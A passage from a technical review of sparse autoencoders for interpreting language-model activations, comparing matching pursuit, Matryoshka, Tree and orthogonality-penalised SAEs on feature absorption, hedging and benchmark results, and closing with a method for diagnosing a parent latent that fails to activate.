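Absorption would produce the same pattern. The atoms in a dictionary of p and q don't overlap. In a dictionary of p and d they overlap by 0.71, but matching pursuit picks only d on a dog text, so no two active atoms overlap. A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 would use both of these overlapping atoms. We would therefore expect a coherent dictionary with incoherent selections if the MP-SAE had learned whole-concept atoms. This pattern doesn't prove absorption, because overlapping siblings or near-duplicate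 atoms would also make the dictionary coherent.

The digits raise a similar doubt. The atoms with the largest average coefficients looked like whole digits, and the encoder tended to pick them in its first few steps. The atoms it used most often looked like pen strokes, and it added them later. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* describes this as a hint of hierarchy, from coarse structure to fine detail. But a stroke is a part of a digit, not a special case of one. If an atom for "7" already contains the horizontal bar, the encoder does not need a separate atom for that bar to reconstruct a typical 7, so the bar's latent would be inactive on many images that contain a bar.

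As the number of steps grew, the combinations of active latents kept getting more varied in the MP-SAE, but their variety soon levelled off in the standard SAEs. Costa and colleagues attribute the increase to the model separating more of the structure in the data. The increase could also come from corrective atoms, because matching pursuit may correct similar inputs with different atoms.

The results on CLIP are more encouraging. CLIP represents images and captions in one space, yet ordinary SAEs trained on both learned mostly separate latents for each. These latents resemble whole-concept atoms, since each combines some content with its source, either image or caption. Many of the MP-SAE's latents responded to both images and captions. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or captions and leave the shared content in the residual. However, their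 score compares a latent's average activation on images with its average activation on captions, so a latent that makes small corrections to both would also appear shared.

They describe the MP-SAE as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a better general-purpose SAE. They warn that it may suit flat or entangled features poorly and that a greedy encoder may be brittle under extreme noise.

### A test on Gemma-2-2B

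David Chanin tested MP-SAEs on a language model in 2025 and found good reconstruction but poor benchmark scores, a pattern that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later reproduced on synthetic data. Chanin trained three MP-SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B using 300 million tokens each. Two stopped when the residual was small enough or after a maximum of 300 or 400 steps, and their average L0 was about 85 and 265. The third always ran 85 steps. For comparison, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data at the same two sparsity levels.

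The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. In sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a concept, all the MP-SAEs scored clearly below the other designs, with one latent and with 16. On SAEBench's absorption score, the MP-SAEs did much worse than the traditional SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs did best.

Chanin had hoped for the opposite result, and couldn't think of a reason the absorption score would be invalid for MP-SAEs. Chanin also cautioned that these were impressions from training a few models, not a rigorous analysis. The impressions come from one layer of one language model.

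The MP-SAEs were also slow to train. With a cap on the number of steps, the two variable-length ones took roughly 24 hours on one GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Without a cap, training could take more than 100 hours. The version with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times faster than the variable-length ones and reconstructed slightly better than the one with a similar L0, so varying the number of steps had no visible benefit.

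Chanin noticed one oddity in the sparser MP-SAEs. The decoder vectors began with length 1, but nothing kept them there, and they became shorter during training. Chanin left open whether this was a flaw or a sensible response to overlapping features. The algebra suggests one possible benefit. If a decoder vector has length s and direction u, the encoder computes the coefficient s⟨r, u⟩ and subtracts

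s²⟨r, u⟩u

from the residual, which is less than the full projection when s is below 1. On the input a₁ + a₂, where the atoms overlap by 0.5, a full projection subtracts 1.5a₁. With s = 0.82, the encoder subtracts exactly a₁ and leaves a₂ intact. Since signed selection can rarely lower a coefficient later, taking a smaller first step may prevent errors that the encoder couldn't undo.

### A benchmark with known features

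Nobody can check whether an SAE's latents match a language model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to make this check possible. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A child is active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Base rates range from 40% of inputs for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest.

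They trained five designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million inputs, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five runs per setting. One score, which they call MCC, pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine between their directions. O'Neill and colleagues use the same name for a correlation between coefficients. The other score is the F1 of each latent as a detector of its closest feature.

The MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both scores. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite their weak reconstruction. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to detect features much better than the SAEs did.

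The geometry was close to what the MP-SAE is designed for. Each child had its own direction, nearly perpendicular to its parent's, so the true dictionary consisted of difference atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried deeper trees, with two children per feature and up to six levels below the root. The MP-SAE again had the best reconstruction but poor scores.

In runs at an L0 of 25, MP-SAEs reconstructed better but matched the true features less well as directions overlapped more. The runs increased the overlap by putting the same features in fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256. For random directions, this raises an atom's largest overlap with any other atom from about 0.11 to 0.26 on average.

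A rough calculation shows how much an MP-SAE could gain from such overlaps. Suppose the residual is unrelated to any of the encoder's atoms, perhaps because it consists of features that have no latent. The best match among 4,096 random directions still has a cosine with that residual of about 0.09 in 1,536 dimensions, 0.13 in 768 and 0.23 in 256. One matching pursuit step therefore removes 0.9%, 1.7% or 5% of its squared length, respectively. Over 25 steps, the encoder can remove more than half of such a residual in 256 dimensions, but less than a fifth in 1,536. These picks improve the reconstruction without identifying anything in the input. A one-shot encoder gains less from such matches, because atoms that resemble the same vector also tend to resemble each other, and it adds them all without subtracting what they share.

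The benchmark shows that MP-SAEs can reconstruct well with the wrong features, but it doesn't show that absorption is the cause. Training also strongly favors hedging when an SAE has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and neither score distinguishes absorption from hedging.

### Why subtraction could encourage absorption

Once an SAE has learned the absorbing atom d, matching pursuit doesn't activate the "animal" latent on dog texts, because subtracting d removes all of p from the residual. This explanation is an inference from the "animal" and "dog" example, not an experimental result.

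A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps the parent active, and the resulting error pushes training back towards q. An encoder with its own weights can turn the parent off, but unless enough other latents outscore the parent, it must learn to do so by changing the parent's encoder direction from p to p − q.

A linear encoder needs a separate exception for each additional child. With ten children, the parent's encoder direction becomes p − q₁ − … − q₁₀, which has length √11, or about 3.3, so it picks up 3.3 times as much interference from unrelated features as p does. With 34 random features active in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of the interference in the parent's score rises from about 0.2 to about 0.7, while the true signal is only 1. Absorption by many children therefore makes a linear encoder's parent latent unreliable, while a matching pursuit encoder can keep the parent inactive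 for any number of children without this added interference.

Matching pursuit also makes it easier for the child's atom to move from q to d during training. Let the child's atom be q + δp, scaled to length 1, so that δ = 0 gives q and δ = 1 gives d. The squared errors on the dog text are as follows.

| δ | Tied TopK encoder, k = 2 | Matching pursuit, two steps | Matching pursuit, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
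| 0 (atom q) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 1 (atom d) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the tied encoder, moving towards d increases the error all the way. With two steps of matching pursuit, the error never exceeds 0.043 and returns to zero at d. With only one step available for the dog text, moving towards d reduces the error all the way. An MP-SAE has to divide its steps among all the features in the activation, so an atom that represents both "animal" and "dog" in one step frees a step for another feature.

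The pressure towards absorption comes from having too few steps, so this reasoning doesn't imply that every MP-SAE will absorb features. If the dictionary already contains p and q and there are enough steps for every active feature, d offers no improvement.

### Can the results be reconciled?

Having too few steps could explain why the small tree and Gemma-2-2B gave opposite results. On the tree, with only 20 concepts, the encoder may have had enough steps for every feature present. A language model's activations may well contain more features than any practical number of steps can cover.

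The benchmark results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Inputs had 34 active features on average, and the MP-SAEs still did poorly with 45 steps. But extra steps cause a separate problem because these MP-SAEs always used every step. Once the encoder had accounted for the features it had learned, the remaining steps could only fit the residual.

Adding steps to an MP-SAE also reduces absorption less than raising k in a TopK SAE. A parent is more likely to stay active when k is larger, and Zhang and colleagues found less absorption in SAEs that were less sparse. In an MP-SAE with the atom d, extra steps can't bring the parent back on the dog text because the residual no longer contains any of p. This could explain why MP-SAEs did badly on absorption in Chanin's test, which included an MP-SAE with an L0 of 265.

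Dictionary width could also explain some of the difference between the experiments. Absorption is more common in wider SAEs, and Chanin's had about 32,000 latents. But the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in that test were just as wide, so width alone can't explain why the MP-SAEs did worse than those two.

Overlap between directions has better support. The MP-SAE did worse on the small tree when siblings overlapped strongly, and worse on the benchmark when all the features did. Training can add more overlap. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs with their own method, which solves for each input's coefficients separately. They found that ReLU SAEs and MP-SAEs were particularly prone to learning duplicate atoms.

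Choi and colleagues also trained each design from three random starting points. MP-SAEs from different starting points tended to learn similar atoms, but the coefficients of the matched atoms agreed much less well. We would expect this from a greedy encoder with overlapping atoms, where a small change in the input or the dictionary can determine which of two similar atoms takes the shared part. The agreement between the atoms may be weaker than it looks, because duplicates can inflate that measure.

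Another possibility is that MP-SAEs suit vision models better than language models. Choi and colleagues ran sparse probing on two models of each type, using SAEs with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128.

| Model | Latents used | MP-SAE | Range of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.24–0.52 |
| CLIP (vision) | 5 | 0.57 | 0.46–0.55 |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.24–0.45 |
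| DINOv2 (vision) | 5 | 0.54 | 0.47–0.53 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 5 | 0.74 | 0.78–0.80 |
| GPT-2 small (language) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.74–0.75 |
| GPT-2 small (language) | 5 | 0.75 | 0.79–0.80 |

The vision scores measure average precision and the language scores measure the area under the ROC curve, so scores are comparable only within a row. The MP-SAE ranked at or near the top on both vision models and last on both language models. Costa and colleagues' good results on vision models and Chanin's bad results on Gemma-2-2B may therefore both be right.

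The type of task may explain part of this reversal. The vision tasks involve identifying the class of an image, which is often quite specific, and a whole-concept atom can be a good detector for a specific class. Text tasks more often involve detecting a general property, such as whether a passage is in French, and absorption causes latents for general properties to fail to activate on some examples. This explanation is a guess, and the experiments also differ in other ways. Choi and colleagues took the vision activations from the next-to-last layer and the language activations from layer 9, and they didn't measure absorption.

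### Can the absorption score be trusted here?

SAEBench's absorption score may not mean quite the same thing for an MP-SAE as for an ordinary SAE. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes the score as depending on how much of a letter's probe direction comes from latents other than the main ones.

A greedy encoder can raise this share without any change in the dictionary. For the input p + 0.6q and the atoms p and d, d supplies 60% of the parent's direction in the exact code and 80% after two matching pursuit steps. So some of the MP-SAEs' bad scores may come from how the encoder divides the components between overlapping atoms.

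*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports this average share separately from the rate of full absorption. Greedy selection could also affect the full rate. On p + εq, once matching pursuit has picked d, the parent's score is (1 − ε)/2, half its coefficient in the exact code. The encoder is then more likely to use its remaining steps on atoms for other features before it selects the parent.

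The parent is missing from the active latents in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. The encoder-swap test could separate the two causes. If the absorption score stayed high after a non-negative solver recomputed the codes, the dictionary would be responsible.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* left the absorption score out of its audit, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it does strengthen the probing evidence against MP-SAEs. Chanin found that sae-probes, the collection of probing tasks used in the Gemma-2-2B test, was the most reliable metric examined. When Chanin evaluated the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, its one-latent accuracy varied so little that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would be meaningful.

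The audit also checked a synthetic version of sparse probing on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, including MP-SAEs. On tasks that tested a single feature common enough for the SAE to learn, the one-latent score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the SAE's directions matched the true features. For features too rare to learn, the correlation was close to zero, as it should be.

However, probing uses only the latents' activations, so an ordinary SAE's probing scores didn't change when Chanin shuffled its decoder directions. The MP-SAEs' low scores therefore show that their activations detect the tested concepts poorly, but not whether child atoms contain their parents' directions.

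### Matching pursuit on stored activations

One can build a dictionary directly from activations instead of training it. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) start with a few common activations and process the training text in order. They encode each new activation by matching pursuit over the stored ones. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, they scale the activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Each atom's label is the token and text that produced it.

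These atoms overlap. Every atom contains whatever all activations have in common, much like the shared component in the dictionaries of Soussen and colleagues. Each atom also represents everything about its token, so a stored activation for a dog includes the "animal" direction.

In the "animal" and "dog" hierarchy, suppose the dictionary contains p and the next activation is p + q. Using p alone leaves a squared error of 1. If the threshold is below 1, ITDA stores (p + q)/√2, which is d. It can't store q, because q never occurs without p. ITDA therefore builds the absorbing dictionary without any training loss that rewards absorption.

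The order of the texts also matters. If the dog text comes first, the dictionary starts with d, and the general animal text p then has a squared error of 0.5. With a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the method never stores p, so it encodes general animal texts as weak examples of dogs. Leask and colleagues suspect that the order of the data could be very important.

In one example, they decomposed an activation from a medical abstract about robot-assisted artery repair using 40 atoms from Llama 3.1 70B. The three largest coefficients, from 5.1 down to 3.1, belonged to atoms from other medical texts. Atoms from a text about a Lego set and another about a baked meal had coefficients of about 0.8. These could be corrections to the large medical atoms, or they could reflect something the texts share that a reader wouldn't notice.

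ITDA's main advantage is that it needs only about 1% of the training time of an SAE, which let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B it did substantially worse than SAEs. So ITDA's overlapping atoms don't bring the better reconstruction that the MP-SAE's do, perhaps because no training adapts ITDA's atoms to the encoder.

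Leask and colleagues don't report an absorption score for ITDA, and they urge caution about applying SAEBench to it. They left out two SAEBench tests, which make assumptions about the decoder that ITDA doesn't meet. They also consider ITDA's sparse probing scores not directly comparable with those of SAEs, partly because ITDA selects atoms by absolute value and so allows negative coefficients.

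## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

A better selection algorithm can correct a bad choice among good atoms, but when the child's atom already contains the parent's direction, only a different dictionary can make the parent latent necessary. Better selection requires more computation on each input, while a better dictionary usually reduces reconstruction accuracy by some amount.

### Selecting better from a fixed dictionary

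Orthogonal least squares (OLS) makes the same first pick as matching pursuit (MP) and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). From the second step on, it scores each remaining atom d by

|⟨r, d⟩| / ‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to the atoms already chosen. The square of this score is exactly how much the squared error would fall if d joined the code and OLS refitted all the coefficients.

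In the three-atom example, OLS picks c first. The inner products of e₁ and e₂ with the residual are then 0.28. Each overlaps c by 0.6, so its part perpendicular to c has length 0.8, and its OLS score is 0.28/0.8 = 0.35. Suppose the dictionary also has an atom f that is perpendicular to c, extends into a fourth dimension, and scores 0.30 under both rules. OMP picks f next, but OLS picks e₁ and then e₂. The refit then sets c's coefficient to zero, so OLS finds the true code in three steps, one fewer than OMP.

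This advantage is fairly general, because when a wrong atom is picked first, it's usually because it overlaps the true atoms, and OLS raises the scores of atoms that overlap earlier picks. But OLS also raises the scores of wrong atoms that resemble c. Soussen and colleagues prove that OLS can recover any linearly independent set of atoms for at least some coefficients, which isn't true of OMP.

OLS still never removes an atom. It ends with the same wrong code as OMP when the budget is two atoms or when the dictionary contains e₃ = (0, 0, 1).

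A naive implementation of OLS solves a separate least-squares problem for every remaining atom at every step, or about 556,000 problems for 34 steps on the benchmark's 16,384 atoms. A recursive version takes much less computation. If u is the unit vector along the newest atom's perpendicular part, adding that atom lowers ‖d⊥‖² by ⟨u, d⟩² and ⟨r, d⟩ by ⟨r, u⟩⟨u, d⟩, so a single inner product per atom updates both parts of the score. This takes about 557,000 inner products in total, the same as MP.

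Sturm and Shynk change the selection rule to discourage corrective atoms. If x̂ is the current approximation, their score for an atom amounts to

⟨r, d⟩² + η⟨r, d⟩⟨x̂, d⟩

The second term is d's interference with the existing model, weighted by η. A positive η favours atoms that reinforce the model over atoms that cancel parts of it. Since x = x̂ + r, setting η to 1 turns the score into ⟨r, d⟩⟨x, d⟩, so an atom has to match both the residual and the original input to score well.

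This fixes the example with e₃. After picking c, ordinary OMP picks e₃, whose inner product with the residual is −0.635. But e₃ is perpendicular to the input, so with η = 1 its score is zero, while e₁ and e₂ score 0.28. The method picks e₁, then e₂, and the refit removes c's contribution. Any η above about 0.54 gives the same result. However, the fit after two steps is worse, with a squared error of 0.44 compared with zero for ordinary OMP.

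In Sturm and Shynk's tests, the modified rule reduced the number of atoms OMP needed for a given accuracy from 65 to 42 on the signal with a sudden onset. On the two-humped signal, it reduced the number for OLS from 33 to 24 but didn't reduce it for OMP. The modified rule always chose the same first atom as the original rule, though in both signals that atom's coefficient shrank as the model grew.

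A constant η made plain MP significantly worse. The three-atom example suggests that this is because η can block corrections. In that example, MP corrects its mistake by picking c again with a negative coefficient. That pick has negative interference, so with η = 1 its score is −0.40 and MP never makes it. Sturm and Shynk later found that using the rule only for the first few steps improved some MP models.

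They count the extra computation as one more inner product per atom at each step. An implementation can avoid most of this because ⟨x̂, d⟩ = ⟨x, d⟩ − ⟨r, d⟩, and the algorithm already computed ⟨x, d⟩ at the first step.

Subspace pursuit can actually drop a wrong atom. It takes the number of active atoms, k, as given and works as follows.

1. Start with the k atoms that have the largest absolute inner products with x, and fit their coefficients by least squares.
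2. Add the k atoms that have the largest absolute inner products with the residual.
3. Refit the enlarged set, and keep only the k atoms with the largest absolute coefficients.
4. Refit those k atoms, and repeat from step 2 until the error stops falling.

With e₁, e₂ and c as the dictionary and k = 2, subspace pursuit starts with c and, say, e₁, then adds e₂. The refit gives e₁ and e₂ coefficients of 1 and c a coefficient of 0, so the algorithm discards c. A related algorithm, CoSaMP, adds 2k atoms in each round and skips the final refit.

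Both algorithms revise a set of atoms only if it leaves an error. If the dictionary contains c′ = (0.6, 0.6, −0.529), subspace pursuit starts with c and c′, which reproduce x exactly, and stops. The enlarged set can also be too coherent to give reliable coefficients. If the dictionary contains e₃, the enlarged set has four atoms in three dimensions, so the fit isn't unique. The solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients gives e₁ and e₂ coefficients of 0.64 each and c a coefficient of 0.60, so c is only narrowly dropped.

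| Method | What happens to a wrong first atom | Cost per input, with n atoms |
|---|---|---|
| OMP | Stays, but a later refit can set its coefficient to zero | n inner products and one refit per step |
| OLS | Same as OMP, often after fewer steps | n inner products per step with the recursive version |
| OMP with interference-adapted selection | Stays, but its coefficient tends to shrink | About the same as OMP, plus the choice of η |
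| Subspace pursuit | Can be removed | n inner products and two refits per round |

On the benchmark's dictionary, ten rounds of subspace pursuit would require about 180,000 inner products, a third as many as 34 steps of MP. Subspace pursuit would also require about twenty fits of up to 68 atoms each.

None of these methods recovers an absorbed parent. For example, on the dog text p + q, with p, q and d all in the dictionary and k = 2, subspace pursuit starts with d and one other atom. The fit gives d all the weight and leaves no error, so the algorithm stops.

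### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE trains its general latents to work without the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefix lengths, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors from all the prefixes:

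Σ over prefix lengths m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents.

The two-latent SAE from Chanin and colleagues' proof illustrates how this changes the reward for absorption. In that proof, the sparsity penalty alone made complete absorption (δ = 1) the lowest-loss option.

Now add a prefix that contains only the parent latent, whose activation on the dog text is 1 − δ. The prefix outputs (1 − δ)p, which leaves a squared error of

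‖δp + q‖² = 1 + δ²

If both the full SAE and the prefix carry a sparsity penalty of strength λ, the part of the loss that depends on δ is

δ² − 2λδ

This is lowest at δ = λ. Complete absorption has become slight absorption, provided that λ is small.

A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still frees a latent for other uses. In this example, full absorption adds 1 to the prefix's squared error on every dog text. It lowers the total error only if the freed latent reduces the error elsewhere by more than 1, which would require a feature stronger than the parent. Each additional prefix that contains the parent but not the child increases the error that absorption adds.

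Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and five prefixes. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy because absorption helps an SAE reconstruct the input efficiently with few latents.

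In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words remained complete.

The method protects a parent only if some prefix contains the parent but not its child. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every prefix contains both, and training still rewards absorption. The method also assumes that general features explain more of the variance than specific ones. Suppose dog texts are p + 3q, where p is the animal part and q is the dog part, and that p occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with 3q in 5%. The best single direction then contains 1.9 times as much q as p, so a prefix of one latent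 would mostly represent "dog".

A prefix can also make the SAE lose detail about the children. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues argue heuristically that once a prefix fixes the parent's direction, the SAE represents a child's own part only if its squared length α² exceeds λ, the penalty for an active latent. Without the prefix, their formula allows a penalty twice as high when two children are active, so a Matryoshka SAE may stop representing weak child features at a lower penalty.

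### Hedging in the narrow prefixes

The main objection comes from Chanin and colleagues' work on feature hedging, the mixing of co-occurring features when an SAE has too few latents. A short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, so training can encourage it to mix child features into their parents' directions.

In the hedging example with perpendicular features p and q, the best direction for a single latent contained 0.24 times as much q as p. In a Matryoshka SAE with two latents, the full reconstruction loss moves this direction back towards p. With equal weight on the two losses and no sparsity penalty, the best direction contains 0.12 times as much q as p. The parent latent is therefore active on every animal text, but about 12% more active on dog texts than on texts about animals in general.

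To address their own objection, Chanin and colleagues propose a "balance" Matryoshka SAE, which multiplies each prefix's loss by a weight β. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight could make the two effects cancel. They tested this on a parent feature with three children, using a prefix of one latent, and the SAE learned the features almost perfectly with β = 0.25.

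In the two-latent calculations, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 reduces hedging from 0.12 to 0.05. It also raises the optimal δ from λ to 2.5λ, so some absorption returns.

Chanin and colleagues trained balanced SAEs with five prefixes on Gemma-2-2B, ten times for each setting. Giving each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one produced better results than either an ordinary SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of removing individual concepts, and absorption stayed low. Larger weights for the small prefixes worked better on a related concept-removal test, and the researchers couldn't explain the discrepancy.

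They don't consider balancing a complete solution. The best weight depends on how often each child occurs with its parent, so one weight per prefix can't suit every feature. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It arranges the latents in two or four levels and assigns each child a parent on a lower-numbered level, though some latents have no parent. If the parent is inactive, the encoder sets the child's activation to zero.

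If d is a child of p, the code √2d is no longer available for the dog text, because d can't be active without p. This rule alone would still let the parent have an activation of 0.01 while d supplied everything else. The training loss prevents this by requiring the first level to reconstruct the input on its own, then the first two levels together, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

The paper's experiments used GPT-2 small, SAEs with about 24,000 latents, and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both. MP-SAEs reconstructed best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, which agrees with Chanin's results on Gemma-2-2B.

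The main drawback is dead latents, which never become active. A child whose parent is rarely active gets little training, so the procedure periodically moves dead children to parents with more unexplained error. In one four-level run, this cut the share of dead latents on the third level from 8% to almost zero, though that run also applied an extra loss on every level to revive dead latents. The main experiments applied this loss only on the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

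The tree also imposes a structure that the features may not have. A latent for "home" could belong under both "starts with H" and "buildings", but the tree allows it only one parent. Many of the absorbing latents that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found were also often active on tokens without the parent feature, which the gate would prevent.

The gate also does not ensure that parent and child are related in meaning. One parent latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was rarely active without this parent, but the parent's activation on those words was low and apparently spurious. *Tree SAE* therefore also checks whether the parent's decoder direction helps reconstruct the child's concept.

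### Penalising correlated decoder directions

Absorption makes the decoder directions of parent and child overlap, so another remedy is to penalise overlap directly. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds such a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step, it randomly divides the latents into groups of about 8,000 and finds the largest cosine between each latent's decoder direction and any other in its group. The penalty is the average square of these cosines. Because of the grouping, the computation needed for the penalty grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square.

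They compared SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of two language models.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B: mean cosine with nearest latent | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3-8B: absorption rate | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3-8B: variance explained | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
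| Llama-3-8B: mean cosine with nearest latent | 0.327 | 0.149 | 0.107 |

OrtSAE roughly halves absorption and loses less than 0.01 of the variance explained. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption much further but lose 0.03 to 0.05.

OrtSAE's latents overlap less than the Matryoshka SAE's, yet it has more absorption, so low overlap between nearest neighbours doesn't guarantee low absorption. This may be because absorption can happen even when the overlap is small. The latent for "short" absorbed the "starts with S" feature with a cosine of only 0.12. For comparison, the largest cosine between a given latent and 8,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activation space would typically be about 0.08. A penalty on squared cosines has very little effect on an overlap of 0.12, and none if the latent has a closer neighbour in its group.

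The penalty can also remove correlations that are real, because it depends only on the decoder directions and not on why they overlap. Suppose two true features have directions a₁ and a₂ with an inner product of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. If the penalty pushes the learned atoms b₁ and b₂ apart to 90 degrees, each ends up 15 degrees from the true direction. An input containing only a₁ then becomes

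0.97b₁ + 0.26b₂

The second latent is active even though its feature is absent. Leaving it out would produce a squared error of about 0.07. Pairs like "Christmas" and "December", whose directions aligned in Prieto and colleagues' experiment, are at risk of this kind of false activation.

The small loss of variance suggests that the penalty doesn't do this on a large scale, but it could still do so for particular features. Korznikov and colleagues found that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every latent in the BatchTopK SAE, while only 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's latents were that dissimilar to every OrtSAE latent. They interpret the 9% as new features, but some could be real directions that the penalty pushed away from their neighbours. The comparison can't distinguish the two without known true features.

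*C²R* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy rare features too early in training. Its penalty depends on both how active the latents are and how much their directions overlap. A penalty based on the conditional orthogonality in *From Flat to Hierarchical* would not penalize real overlaps between siblings, but using it would require knowing which latents belong to which level.

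### Diagnosing a silent parent latent

Suppose a latent seems to represent "animal" but is inactive on some texts about animals. A practitioner first needs a list of animal texts compiled without using the latent. Four checks on the texts it missed can then narrow down the cause.

1. Check the decoder cosines. For each active latent, multiply its activation by the cosine between its decoder direction and the parent's. If one or a few latents supply about as much of the parent's direction as the parent latent normally does, absorption is likely. The cosine alone can mislead, as it would for "short". If no active latent supplies much, the cause is probably a tight budget or a feature that the model doesn't represent on these texts.

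2. Compare the greedy coefficients with refitted ones. Add the parent to the active latents, keep all the atoms fixed, and recompute the coefficients by non-negative least squares. If the parent rises to its usual value while another latent falls towards zero, the encoder chose badly, as MP did with c. If the parent stays at zero, the other atoms have made it redundant. A value in between, such as 0.4 on p + 0.6q, points to an atom that contains part of the parent's direction.

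3. Increase the step budget, or k in a TopK SAE. If the parent appears with its usual coefficient, the budget was too small. A very small or negative coefficient suggests that the parent is only correcting other atoms. If the parent never appears, absorption becomes more likely. With a TopK SAE, this check should include texts that aren't about animals, because a larger k can also make the latent active where it shouldn't be.

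4. Compare with a supervised probe. Train a linear classifier for "animal" on the model's activations, then apply it to the missed texts and to the SAE's reconstructions of them. If it fails on the activations themselves, the model may not represent the feature linearly there, and the SAE isn't at fault. If it succeeds on the activations but fails on the reconstructions, the SAE has lost the feature. If it succeeds on both, other latents are carrying the feature, and the second check helps to show whether selection or the dictionary is responsible.

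Fixing a selection error requires a different solver but no retraining, since the dictionary stays the same. Absorption requires a new dictionary, unless the only goal is to detect animals, for which the probe from the fourth check is enough.
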